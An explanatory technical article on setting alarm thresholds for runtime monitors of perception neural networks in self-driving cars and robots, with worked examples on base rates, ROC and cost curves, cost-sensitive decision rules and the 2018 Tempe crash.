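# Choosing alarm thresholds for perception monitors when hazards are rare

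## What does an alarm threshold decide, and what changes when hazards are rare?

A perception monitor checks, during operation, how far a vehicle or robot can rely on the neural network that recognises its surroundings. For each moment, or each short stretch of driving, the monitor computes a score that rises as the network's output looks more suspect. When the score reaches a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and the vehicle slows, stops or hands over to a person; otherwise the vehicle carries on. If the threshold is too low, the vehicle repeatedly brakes when there is no hazard, but if it is too high, the vehicle may drive on when the network has missed a pedestrian.

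Alarm thresholds for perception monitors are hard to choose because dangerous errors make up a tiny share of operation in any system good enough to deploy. Suppose one minute in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor that catches 95% of the dangerous minutes and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would raise more than 500 false alarms for each real one.

### From the camera to the brake

*FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor to a simulated car that parks itself. A detector network turns each camera image into a list of objects with positions, and the car plans its path around them. The monitor runs the same image through a different network, which estimates the distance of every pixel, and then uses ordinary image processing to pick out objects close to the car. It compares the two sets of objects by measuring how much their boxes overlap in the image, and by what fraction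 the detector places an object further away than the distance map does. A few fuzzy rules, which use grades such as "low" and "medium" instead of sharp limits, combine these two measures into one risk score. When the score passes 0.5, a separate controller starts to slow the car.

In one of their scenarios, a cow stands in the car's path. The detector was not trained on cows and will probably miss it. The distance map still shows something solid nearby, so the two sets of objects don't match, the score rises and the car brakes. Without the monitor, the car hits the cow. Liao and colleagues set the threshold of 0.5 by trial and report that the car avoided more than 80% of collisions. They don't report how often it braked with nothing in front of it, which also depends on the threshold.

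Monitors typically have to find errors indirectly, as this one does through a separate network, because the true positions of objects are not available during operation (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*). A monitor can compare the output with another sensor, test it against physics or other knowledge of the domain, check whether it stays consistent from one frame to the next, or look at the activity inside the network. These methods give evidence of an error but not proof. In ordinary street scenes, the distance-map method of Liao and colleagues recovered 382 of the 1,279 objects that the detector had missed, but it also failed to find about a quarter of the objects that the detector had got right. Scores for moments when the detector is right therefore overlap with scores for moments when it is wrong, and no threshold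 separates them cleanly.

An alarm's value depends on how the system responds and whether it has time to do so. The obvious fallback is a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a 2025 survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, notes that such a controller is hard to build for a machine that steers by vision. The usual choices are to return control to a human driver, which is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. The survey adds that most detection studies never examine the response. A car also keeps moving between the error and the alarm, and if that gap is too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision.

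### Strange inputs and wrong outputs

A false-alarm rate means little until it is clear what the monitor is meant to detect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares two aims. Some monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, images unlike those in the training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. Others are meant to detect wrong outputs, whatever the image looks like, which Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. Both kinds often use the same methods, but testers use different labels to mark each alarm right or wrong.

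In one of their examples, a network that sorts small photographs into classes such as cat, truck and ship is right on 93.7% of the original test images. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when the images are brightened by a factor of two, and to 37.9% at a factor of four. A monitor that raises an alarm on every image brightened by two is flawless at detecting unfamiliar inputs but poor at detecting wrong outputs, because the network classified about four in five of those images correctly.

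The opposite case, an ordinary photograph that the network gets wrong, is more dangerous. A monitor designed to detect unfamiliar inputs should raise no alarm, and testers who evaluate it on that aim count the missed error as a success. Guérin and colleagues also object that there is no clear point at which an input becomes unfamiliar, such as how much a photograph must be brightened to qualify. They conclude that monitors should detect wrong outputs instead.

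Later work has kept both aims but has not settled on a vocabulary. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It distinguishes wrong-output and unfamiliar-input monitors from operating-domain monitors, which check whether the weather, region or time of day is within the conditions the designers specified. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) has its own definition of "out-of-model-scope", under which an input is out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its final estimate normally relies. Under that definition, a monitor can be right to reject a correct estimate. Two papers can therefore report false-alarm rates for the same kind of aircraft task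 but count different things as false alarms.

A wrong output is often harmless. Ferreira and colleagues contrast a missed pedestrian with a tree that the network labels as a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour. Fränzle and Hein explain more generally in *Safer Than Perception* (2024) that decisions rest on many percepts at once, and single errors can mask each other. For example, a car does not need the exact number of people on a pedestrian lane to decide whether it may cross. They cite object detection rates that often fall below two thirds in poor visibility, while human drivers cover more than a million kilometres between accidents with injuries. Because network errors are common and hazards are rare, a test that counts every network error poses a much easier problem than detecting hazards in deployment.

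Here, a hazard is a segment of operation in which perception is wrong enough to endanger the system. Every other segment is normal, even if it contains a strange image or a harmless perception error, and an alarm on a normal segment is a false alarm.

### Two errors and the curve between them

The calculations from here on use an invented example. Driving is divided into one-minute segments, and one segment in 10,000 is a hazard. This share is the base rate. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is about one hazard per week of uninterrupted driving. The monitor gives each segment one score. Scores on normal segments follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores on hazards follow the same distribution, but with mean 3.

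The base rate is, if anything, too high. At an average of 50 km/h, one hazard in 10,000 minutes is one every 8,300 km or so, whereas Fränzle and Hein mention a million kilometres for human drivers. Not every hazard ends in an accident, but hazards would probably still have to be rarer than this in a real vehicle, which would make every figure below worse.

A threshold produces two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal segments in which the monitor raises an alarm. The miss rate is the share of hazards in which it does not, and one minus the miss rate is the detection rate. In the example both follow from the bell curves. With a threshold of 1.645, 5% of normal scores lie above the line, and so do 91% of hazard scores. Moving the threshold up lowers both figures:

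| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms in 10,000 segments | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.36 | 8.8% | 95% | 877 | 1 in 920 |
| 1.645 | 5% | 91% | 500 | 1 in 550 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 100 | 1 in 130 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% | 10 | 1 in 23 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 24% | 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 4.25 | 0.001% | 11% | 0.1 | 1 in 2 |

Each row is an operating point. Plotting the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the monitor never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where it always does. A monitor that raises alarms at random has a curve along the diagonal between those corners, while a useful monitor's curve bends towards the top left. Choosing a threshold selects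 a point on the curve, but improving the curve requires a better monitor.

### How many alarms are real

The last column of the table shows the precision, which is the share of alarms that correspond to a real hazard. The error rates alone don't determine the precision, because it also depends on how common hazards are.

Take the round figures from the beginning, 95% detection and 5% false alarms. (This monitor is slightly better than the one in the example, which at 5% false alarms catches 91%.) Among 10,000 segments there is one hazard, and the monitor catches it with probability 0.95. The other 9,999 segments are normal, and 5% of them, about 500, set off an alarm. So there are about 501 alarms, of which 0.95 are real on average, or one in 530. Bayes' rule expresses the same count for any monitor. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate,

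precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

When hazards are rare, 1 − b is close to 1, so the ratio of real alarms to false ones is about b × d / f. Raising d from 95% to 100% improves that ratio by about a twentieth, while cutting f to a tenth of its value improves it tenfold. For half of all alarms to be real, f must fall to about b × d, which here is 0.95 in 10,000. That is about one false alarm per week of driving, compared with one every twenty minutes when f is 5%.

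The monitor in the example reaches a precision of one half only when its threshold rises to about 4.25, where it misses almost nine in ten hazards. Raising the threshold reduces detections as well as false alarms, so the value of f needed for that precision also keeps falling.

The argument comes from a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate. Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that touch ten records each. Even with perfect detection, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means that only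 two thirds of the alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and Axelsson expected that "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He concluded that intrusion detection is limited by the ability to suppress false alarms rather than the ability to recognise attacks. Several of the detectors whose published results he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for his scenario.

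Part of Axelsson's argument does not apply directly to a car that brakes on its own. He worried that a security officer would stop heeding the alarms, and he cited studies of operators in power stations and mills to suggest that people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. The same problem arises when a car hands over to its driver, but a car that brakes on its own does so at every alarm, 500 times a week. How much precision such a system needs depends on how bad a needless stop is, and one half is only a convenient reference point.

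Rarity also makes plain accuracy useless for judging a monitor. In the example, a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct on 99.99% of the segments, even though it misses every hazard.

### What published monitors achieve

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) reports one of the few early results that include both alarm rate and precision. Its monitor stores which neurons in a late layer are on for each training image that the network classifies correctly. In operation, it raises an alarm when the current pattern differs from every stored pattern by more than a threshold number of neurons. On images of German traffic signs, a threshold of zero produced alarms on 32.92% of images, with a precision of 10.13%, meaning that share of the alarms fell on misclassified images. Raising the threshold to three reduced alarms to 4.58% of images and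 increased precision to 54.54%.

More than half of the alarms were real, but the network was wrong on 3.27% of the images, over 300 times the base rate in the running example. At the better setting, false alarms came to about 2.1% of images. At that rate, 10,000 segments with a single hazard would produce about 210 false alarms and at most one real one. On handwritten digits in the same paper, precision rose from 10.70% to 31.66% as the monitor became more tolerant, but by the published figures the share of errors it caught fell from about 69% to about 16%.

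Newer monitors score better on detection, but hazards are still far from rare in their test sets. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that checks a driving network's output against rules, for instance that a pedestrian close to the car cannot vanish from the scene without leaving it. In 100 deliberately hard scenarios, the monitor caught 29 of the network's 31 silent failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, and the paper reports with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 3.6%. If a scenario counts as one segment, that range allows anywhere from 0 to 360 false alarms a week, and the precision could be anywhere from close to perfect to below 1 in 380.

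Work on robots from late 2026 reports rates on a similar scale, though for monitors that watch a robot's whole control network rather than perception alone. *RESCUE* (2026) tested a monitor set for 5% false alarms. On new runs, it flagged 87.9% of failures and 7.25% of successes. That false-alarm rate is about seven times the break-even rate in the paper's own cost accounting. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold held false alarms at 8.2% to 8.9% of successful runs across most simulated test suites. Both papers count alarms per whole run, a longer unit than the minute used in the example, so the rates are not directly comparable. If only one run in 10,000 failed, the monitor in *RESCUE* would raise over 800 false alarms for each real one.

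### Scores that leave the threshold out

Research on monitors usually reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) as its main result, and most of it reports neither precision nor any single operating point. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen normal segment, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor in the running example has an AUROC of 0.983, which would look excellent in a results table.

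When hazards are rare, the threshold has to be set where the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000. That part of the ROC curve covers only a thousandth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.001 to the AUROC. Within that range, a monitor that catches every hazard gains only 0.001 over one that catches none.

Another common figure fixes the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of normal data, and then reports the share of errors it misses or catches. This is an operating point at least, but it is the 5% false-alarm rate again, with its 500 false alarms a week, some 500 times too far to the right for a precision of one half. Three invented monitors show how little either figure says about the far left. Their normal scores are those of the running example, and only the hazard scores differ:

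| Hazard scores | AUROC | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2.37, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.983 | 92.7% | 0.35% |
| mean 3, standard deviation 1 (running example) | 0.983 | 91.2% | 24% |
| mean 4.74, standard deviation 2 | 0.983 | 93.9% | 70% |

The three monitors have the same AUROC, and at a 5% false alarm rate the shares of hazards they catch are within three points of each other. At one false alarm in 10,000, the bottom monitor catches 200 times as many hazards as the top one. The top monitor also beats the running example at 5%, so a team that chose between those two by their 5% results would pick the one that does worse at one in 10,000. Real scores are not bell-shaped, especially in their tails, and there is no reason to expect AUROC or the 5% results to be a better guide for them.

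Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not help anyone find it. In their experiments on image classifiers, they chose thresholds by F1, a common measure that averages precision and detection rate, and in 116 of 864 trials the resulting monitor rejected every test image. They attribute this to the imbalance between correct and wrong predictions in the tuning sets. If errors make up 80% of the tuning data, a monitor that rejects everything has a precision of 80%, a detection rate of 100% and a high F1 of 0.89.

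One of their remedies was the g-mean, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of normal data accepted. It prevents the collapse, but it also ignores the base rate. In the running example, the g-mean is highest at a threshold of 1.5, where the monitor catches 93% of hazards and raises about 670 false alarms a week, so only one alarm in 720 is real. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of the same two shares, also ignores the base rate. *ReAP* (2026), a robot monitor, uses it as one of three measures. The 95%-and-5% monitor has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 whether hazards make up half of all segments or one in 10,000.

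Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (recall is the detection rate) when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. This is better advice, but the precision is measured on the test set and depends on how common hazards are there. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 95% on a test set that is half hazards, 16% on one with 1% hazards, and 0.19% at the base rate of the example. Test sets nearly always contain a far higher proportion of hazards than the road does, because at that base rate it takes about 10,000 minutes of recording to capture one. If a paper gives both error rates, the formula above can be used to calculate the precision at the true base rate.

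Axelsson enlarged the far left of his ROC plots by cutting off the false-alarm axis at 0.05 for the weaker detectors and at 0.0001 for the stronger ones. This separated the curves of detectors that would have crowded against the left edge of a full plot. Plotting the same region for a perception monitor takes a lot of normal driving. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, a test with 10,000 independent normal segments contains one false alarm on average, and more than a third of such tests contain none.

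## How do the costs of misses and false alarms set the threshold?

An ROC curve shows which pairs of error rates a monitor can reach. Choosing among them requires judging how many times worse it is to miss a hazard than to brake unnecessarily. That ratio and the base rate of hazards then determine the best threshold.

### The cost-minimising rule

Let p be the probability that a segment is a hazard, given its score. Call the cost of a false alarm C_false and the cost of a miss C_miss. An alarm is a mistake only if the segment is normal, so raising one has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Raising none has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

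p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule. He points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the car should brake even when the odds are almost 1,000 to 1 that nothing is wrong. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in money.

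Most monitors produce a score rather than a probability, and for them a second form of the rule is more convenient. The likelihood ratio of a score is the number of times more often hazards produce that score than normal segments do. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a hazard, p / (1 − p), equal the likelihood ratio times b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm when

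likelihood ratio > (1 − b) / b × C_false / C_miss.

This is the standard rule of signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and later made the basis of alarm design (Hansman, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, MIT lecture slides).

*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for rare classes, gives the average cost per segment as (1 − b) × f × C_false + b × (1 − d) × C_miss. Here b is the share of segments that contain a hazard, f is the false-alarm rate, d is the detection rate, and C_false and C_miss are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. Lowering the threshold slightly raises both f and d. This reduces the average cost as long as the gain in d divided by the increase in f is larger than (1 − b) / b × C_false / C_miss. The gain in d divided by the increase in f is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio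 at the threshold. The curve is steep on the left and flattens towards the right, so the designer lowers the threshold until the slope has fallen to (1 − b) / b × C_false / C_miss.

In the running example, with a miss costing 1,000 false alarms, the required slope is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10. The likelihood ratio of a score s is e^(3s − 4.5), which reaches 10 at a score of 2.27. There the monitor raises false alarms on 1.2% of normal segments and misses 23% of hazards. The table gives the expected cost of several thresholds, counted in false alarms:

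| Threshold | False alarms in 10,000 segments | Chance of missing the one hazard | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 668 | 6.7% | 735 |
| 1.645 | 500 | 8.8% | 588 |
| 2.27 | 117 | 23% | 349 |
| 3.09 | 10 | 54% | 546 |
| 4.25 | 0.1 | 89% | 894 |
| no alarms at all | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |

At the optimum, fewer than one alarm in 150 is real. These alarms are still worthwhile because 150 needless stops cost 150, while missing the hazard that comes with them would cost 1,000. Among alarms that only just pass the threshold, about one in 1,000 is real, so these break even. Requiring half of all alarms to be real would mean using a threshold of 4.25, which would more than double the total cost.

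The rule can also favour having no monitor. One of the three invented monitors in the previous section had hazard scores tightly bunched around 2.37. Its likelihood ratio never exceeds 85, so the probability of a hazard given the score never rises above 0.84%. If a miss costs less than about 118 times as much as a false alarm, no score from that monitor justifies an alarm, even though its AUROC is 0.983.

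### Costs hidden in common tuning targets

Any threshold on a curve like this one is the best threshold for some ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost, so designers who choose a threshold also choose a ratio, even if they never state it. That ratio is (1 − b) / b divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

| Tuning target | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms that one miss is worth |
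|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest g-mean or balanced accuracy | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10,000 |
| 5% false alarms | 1.645 | 5% | 8.8% | 6,500 |
| Highest F1 | 3.88 | 0.005% | 81% | 8 |
| Half of all alarms real | 4.25 | 0.001% | 89% | 2.6 |
| Highest plain accuracy | 4.57 | 0.0002% | 94% | 1 |

For the same monitor on the same road, these targets imply that one miss is as bad as anywhere from one to 10,000 false alarms, although they all sound neutral.

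The g-mean and balanced accuracy give equal weight to the detection rate and the share of normal data accepted. Since normal segments are 9,999 times as common as hazards, one missed hazard counts as much as 9,999 false alarms. Feng and colleagues mention the same weighting as a fallback for people who can't agree on costs. It sets the cost of an error on the common class to 1 and the cost of an error on the rare class to the ratio of their frequencies. This is convenient but hard to defend, because if better training halved the number of hazards, the formula would double the cost of each miss even though each crash would be just as bad as before.

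F1 behaves differently because it ignores the normal segments that the monitor correctly lets pass. It equals twice the number of detected hazards, divided by the sum of twice the detected hazards, the false alarms and the misses. If F is the highest F1 a monitor can reach, setting the derivative to zero shows that the best threshold for F1 raises an alarm whenever p exceeds F/2. This is equivalent to treating a miss as (2 − F) / F times as costly as a false alarm. For a perfect monitor, F is 1 and the two errors count equally. In the running example, F is only 0.22, so a miss counts as much as about eight false alarms. The cost ratio implied by F1 therefore depends on how well the monitor performs, not on how bad a crash is.

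The threshold that gives the highest F1 also depends on the share of hazards in the tuning data. On a tuning set with 80% hazards, the same monitor would reach its highest F1 at a threshold of 1.02 instead of 3.88. The F/2 rule explains why some of the monitors that Dang and colleagues tuned by F1 rejected every image. In the earlier example with 80% errors, F/2 is about 44% for a monitor that rejects everything. Even if its score is uninformative, an image has an 80% chance of being an error, well above that limit, so a weak monitor gets its highest F1 by rejecting everything.

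Dang and colleagues also tried F1 after duplicating examples of the rarer class until correct and wrong predictions were roughly balanced. Across 216 trials for each type of tuning set, this version caught more errors than the g-mean, but with more false rejections and lower precision. They sensibly conclude that the choice between the two should depend on what the system is for. A team that has already decided this could write down a cost ratio directly instead of using F1.

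### What a false alarm costs

The cost of a false alarm is the cost of the fallback it triggers. If the fallback is hard braking, it can cause a rear-end crash, so part of that cost can be compared directly with the cost of a miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that one missed hazard in ten leads to a crash and one needless hard stop in 10,000 leads to a crash of similar severity. Counting only crashes, a miss then costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. Discomfort and lost time add to the cost of a false alarm and so lower this ratio. At the threshold of 2.27, a needless stop occurs about every 86 minutes of driving, which a test engineer might accept but a taxi passenger probably would not.

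Some fallbacks are more dangerous than braking. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) examines alarms for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. When one aircraft strays, its neighbour has to break off the landing with a climbing turn, which can lead into terrain or other traffic. Winder and Kuchar argue that the design must count such accidents too, since an alarm system that ignores them may cause them. If one straying aircraft sent every aircraft on the other approach into an evasive turn, air traffic controllers would have to sort out the resulting traffic. Winder and Kuchar think the safest course may be to divert only the aircraft close to the straying one. A narrower fallback makes each false alarm less harmful, so the cost rule justifies a lower threshold.

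When a person has to carry out the response, false alarms do further harm because people respond less often. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that represented flying, while an alarm helped them watch for conflicting traffic. As false alerts became more frequent, the pilots complied with the alarm less often and their tracking improved. This improvement suggests that they were giving the alarm less attention to protect their main task.

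Winder and Kuchar add that trust depends on which alarms the operator *believes* were wrong. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an evasive manoeuvre, so a pilot may dismiss a justified alarm as false or accept a false one as reasonable. They also describe how TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, could sound a false alarm when an aircraft climbed or descended fast just before levelling off, so operating procedures came to discourage pilots from flying that way.

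The expected costs in the table change if drivers ignore some alarms. Suppose, using invented response rates, that a driver acts on only a third of the alarms at a threshold of 2.27, where one in 150 is real, but on nine tenths at 3.09, where one in 23 is real. If ignoring a false alarm costs nothing, the expected cost at 2.27 rises from 349 to about 780, because the driver also ignores most of the real alarms. At 3.09 it is about 590, so the higher threshold is now better. The right threshold for a car that brakes by itself can therefore be much too low for one that alerts its driver.

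### The braking delay in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out the timeline. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and dropped her tracking history at each change, so it failed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

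The system then held back its brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, although the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. When the pause ended, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. As designed, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

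Based on rough arithmetic from the logged speeds, braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² without the one-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the impact speed would still have been over 30 mph. The delay and the limit made needless braking rarer and gentler, but they also made a real emergency worse.

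The pause involves the same trade-off as a threshold on a score. Requiring a hazard to persist for a second removes brief false alarms but delays the response to every real hazard. Uber could accept that delay because it relied on the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. NTSB investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A miss does more harm when the monitor's backup is unreliable, and Uber had overestimated how reliably the operator would step in.

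### Alarms that come too late

A ROC curve counts an alarm as a detection even if it comes 0.2 seconds before impact. *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) replaces it with a "System Operating Characteristic" curve, which shows the trade-off between unnecessary alerts and collisions. An alert is successful only if the collision doesn't happen, so the late alarm is a failure. An alert is unnecessary if the driver would have avoided the hazard anyway. Estimating both takes two sets of simulations from the same starting situation, one without an alert and one in which the driver receives an alert and responds. Comparing the share of runs that end in a collision in each set shows what the alert achieves.

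For a car approaching an obstacle, the threshold in this analysis is a time. Hansman reproduces Kuchar's formula,

alert time = (r − d) / v,

where r is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, and d is the distance the car needs to stop once it starts braking. At an alert time of zero, the braking has to begin at once. Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that needs 50 metres to stop. An alert 70 metres from the obstacle comes one second before braking has to begin, which is all the time the driver has to respond. An earlier alert is more likely to succeed and also more likely to be unnecessary, so varying the alert time traces out a curve, much as varying a score threshold does.

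In the same slides, the distribution of human response times peaks at 1.07 seconds and has a long tail of slower responses. Kuchar found that uncertainty about response time had the most influence on how well a rear-end collision alert performed, while the expected sensor errors made little difference. The finding about sensor errors is unlikely to hold for a perception monitor, because it concerned small measurement errors and a neural network can miss an obstacle altogether. The finding about response time matters for any car that hands over to its driver, because a better monitor score can't help much when the driver might need one second or three.

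Winder and Kuchar describe a rule for when to sound the alarm during parallel landings. A computer repeatedly simulates the evasive turn a pilot would fly if the alarm sounded now, and sounds it when the chance of a collision during that turn reaches 0.001. Until then it waits, because a safe escape is still available and the intruder may correct its course. This limit resembles the 0.1% limit from the cost rule, but it applies to the probability that the response fails, whereas the cost rule's limit applies to p, the probability that the segment is a hazard. Fixing the probability of failure guarantees a minimum level of safety for the escape but gives up direct control over false alarms, since a safe escape can become unavailable even when the aircraft would have passed each other without trouble.

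Timing affects the cost rule through C_miss, which must be the harm that an alarm would have prevented. Elkan shows how easy it is to assign such costs incorrectly, using a popular dataset of German loan applicants. Its cost table gives a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. He recommends measuring all outcomes from one fixed baseline. For a car, the baseline could be driving on undisturbed. The cost of a correct alarm is then the cost of the stop plus that of any harm that still occurs, and C_miss is the cost of a missed hazard minus that total.

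If braking comes too late to prevent half of the harm, C_miss falls from the equivalent of 1,000 false alarms to about 500. The best threshold in the running example then rises from 2.27 to 2.50, and the miss rate from 23% to 31%. A car with poor brakes should therefore raise fewer alarms, because each one prevents less harm. But when the score climbs gradually as the car approaches an obstacle, a lower threshold triggers the alarm earlier, which prevents more harm. The simple cost rule treats the benefit of an alarm as fixed, so it can't weigh these two effects against each other, but Kuchar's paired simulations can.

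### Disputed costs

Feng and colleagues object that putting a value on the two errors is sometimes difficult, or "immoral", and that experts often can't supply one. This is a real problem, but leaving the cost ratio unstated doesn't avoid it, as the table of tuning targets shows. The practical question is how precisely we need to know the ratio.

In the running example, the costs of misses and false alarms set the threshold only fairly loosely. Suppose one group of engineers values a miss at 300 false alarms and another at 3,000. Their best thresholds are 2.67 and 1.90. At a compromise threshold of 2.30, each group's cost is about 20% above its own optimum, and the excess is smaller for any ratio in between. The minimax regret rule chooses the threshold with the smallest worst-case excess. It works well for a tenfold disagreement. For a hundredfold one, from 100 to 10,000, the best compromise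 has about twice the optimal cost at either end, and the groups would do better to narrow the range first.

A cost curve shows the same information for all ratios at once. Its horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and combines the base rate and the costs in a single number, b × C_miss / (b × C_miss + (1 − b) × C_false), which is about 0.09 in the example. Its vertical axis is the expected cost, scaled so that 1 means getting everything wrong. Each threshold is a straight line that runs from its false-alarm rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. The lowest line at any point on the horizontal axis marks the best threshold for that base rate and those costs, and a team can see the range over which its chosen threshold stays close to the lowest line.

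Cost curves also show differences among the three invented monitors that AUROC does not. If a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms and each monitor's threshold is set to minimize expected cost, the expected costs per 10,000 segments are 456, 349 and 188.

Another minimax rule protects against the worst possible *base rate*, which makes it unsuitable for rare hazards. It sets the threshold where the false-alarm rate times C_false equals the miss rate times C_miss, so the expected cost is the same however common hazards are. In the example, the worst base rate is about 16% and the threshold is about −0.24, which makes the car brake in 60% of normal minutes. A designer who knows that hazards are far rarer than 16% should use that knowledge.

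### Costs that change from moment to moment

A single ratio is also too crude because needless braking is a nuisance on an empty street but may be the more dangerous error on a motorway with a lorry close behind. Elkan allows for costs that differ from case to case. In his card-payment example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $10 payment only above 40%.

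Aircraft designers apply the same principle to engine-fire warnings. Hansman gives the example of a system that suppresses these warnings during take-off, when a false alarm is especially harmful. This amounts to setting the threshold infinitely high for a short period.

For a car, the cost ratio can depend on speed, the road and the traffic. In the running example, every tenfold change in the ratio moves the best threshold by 0.77. If a miss were worth 5,000 false alarms on a quiet street and 200 on a crowded motorway, the thresholds would be 1.73 and 2.80. The base rate has the same effect, so a tenfold increase in hazards at night would justify lowering the threshold by 0.77 even if the costs stayed the same. The car can measure its speed from the wheels, but it can detect a lorry behind it only through perception, which may be wrong. A sensible design would therefore adjust the threshold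 mainly on information that doesn't come from the network being monitored. If the car has several responses, such as easing off and braking hard, each has its own false-alarm cost and so its own threshold.

### Probabilities near one in a thousand

The most serious difficulty is technical, because neural networks are poor at distinguishing small probabilities. When a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the rule needs to distinguish a hazard probability of 0.05% from one of 0.2%. Ferreira and colleagues list over-confidence among the basic problems of machine-learned perception. A network can be wrong with high confidence, so its confidence can't be used to detect failures without further work. If a monitor took its probabilities from such a network and they were 100 times too low, it wouldn't raise an alarm until the true probability was about 10%. In the running example, this means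 a threshold of 3.80, a miss rate of 79% and more than twice the minimum cost.

Misjudging the odds of a hazard by some factor has exactly the same effect as getting the cost ratio wrong by that factor. A threefold error in the odds therefore raises the cost by roughly a quarter at most, as with the disputed ratios. The probabilities only have to be right to within a factor of about three, although raw network confidence may not be even that accurate.

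The monitor also doesn't have to output a probability. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be far too close to 0 or 1 but whose ranking of cases is usually sound. He suggests keeping the ranking and finding by experiment the raw score that corresponds to the desired probability. The same approach works for a monitor if higher scores mean more danger, and its developers then only need to find the score at which one segment in 1,000 is a hazard.

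Finding the best threshold takes a lot of driving. In the running example, about 6% of hazards and 0.6% of normal segments score within 0.1 of it. To observe ten hazards in that band, a team would have to record about 164 hazards in total. At one hazard per 10,000 minutes, that would take around three years of uninterrupted driving.

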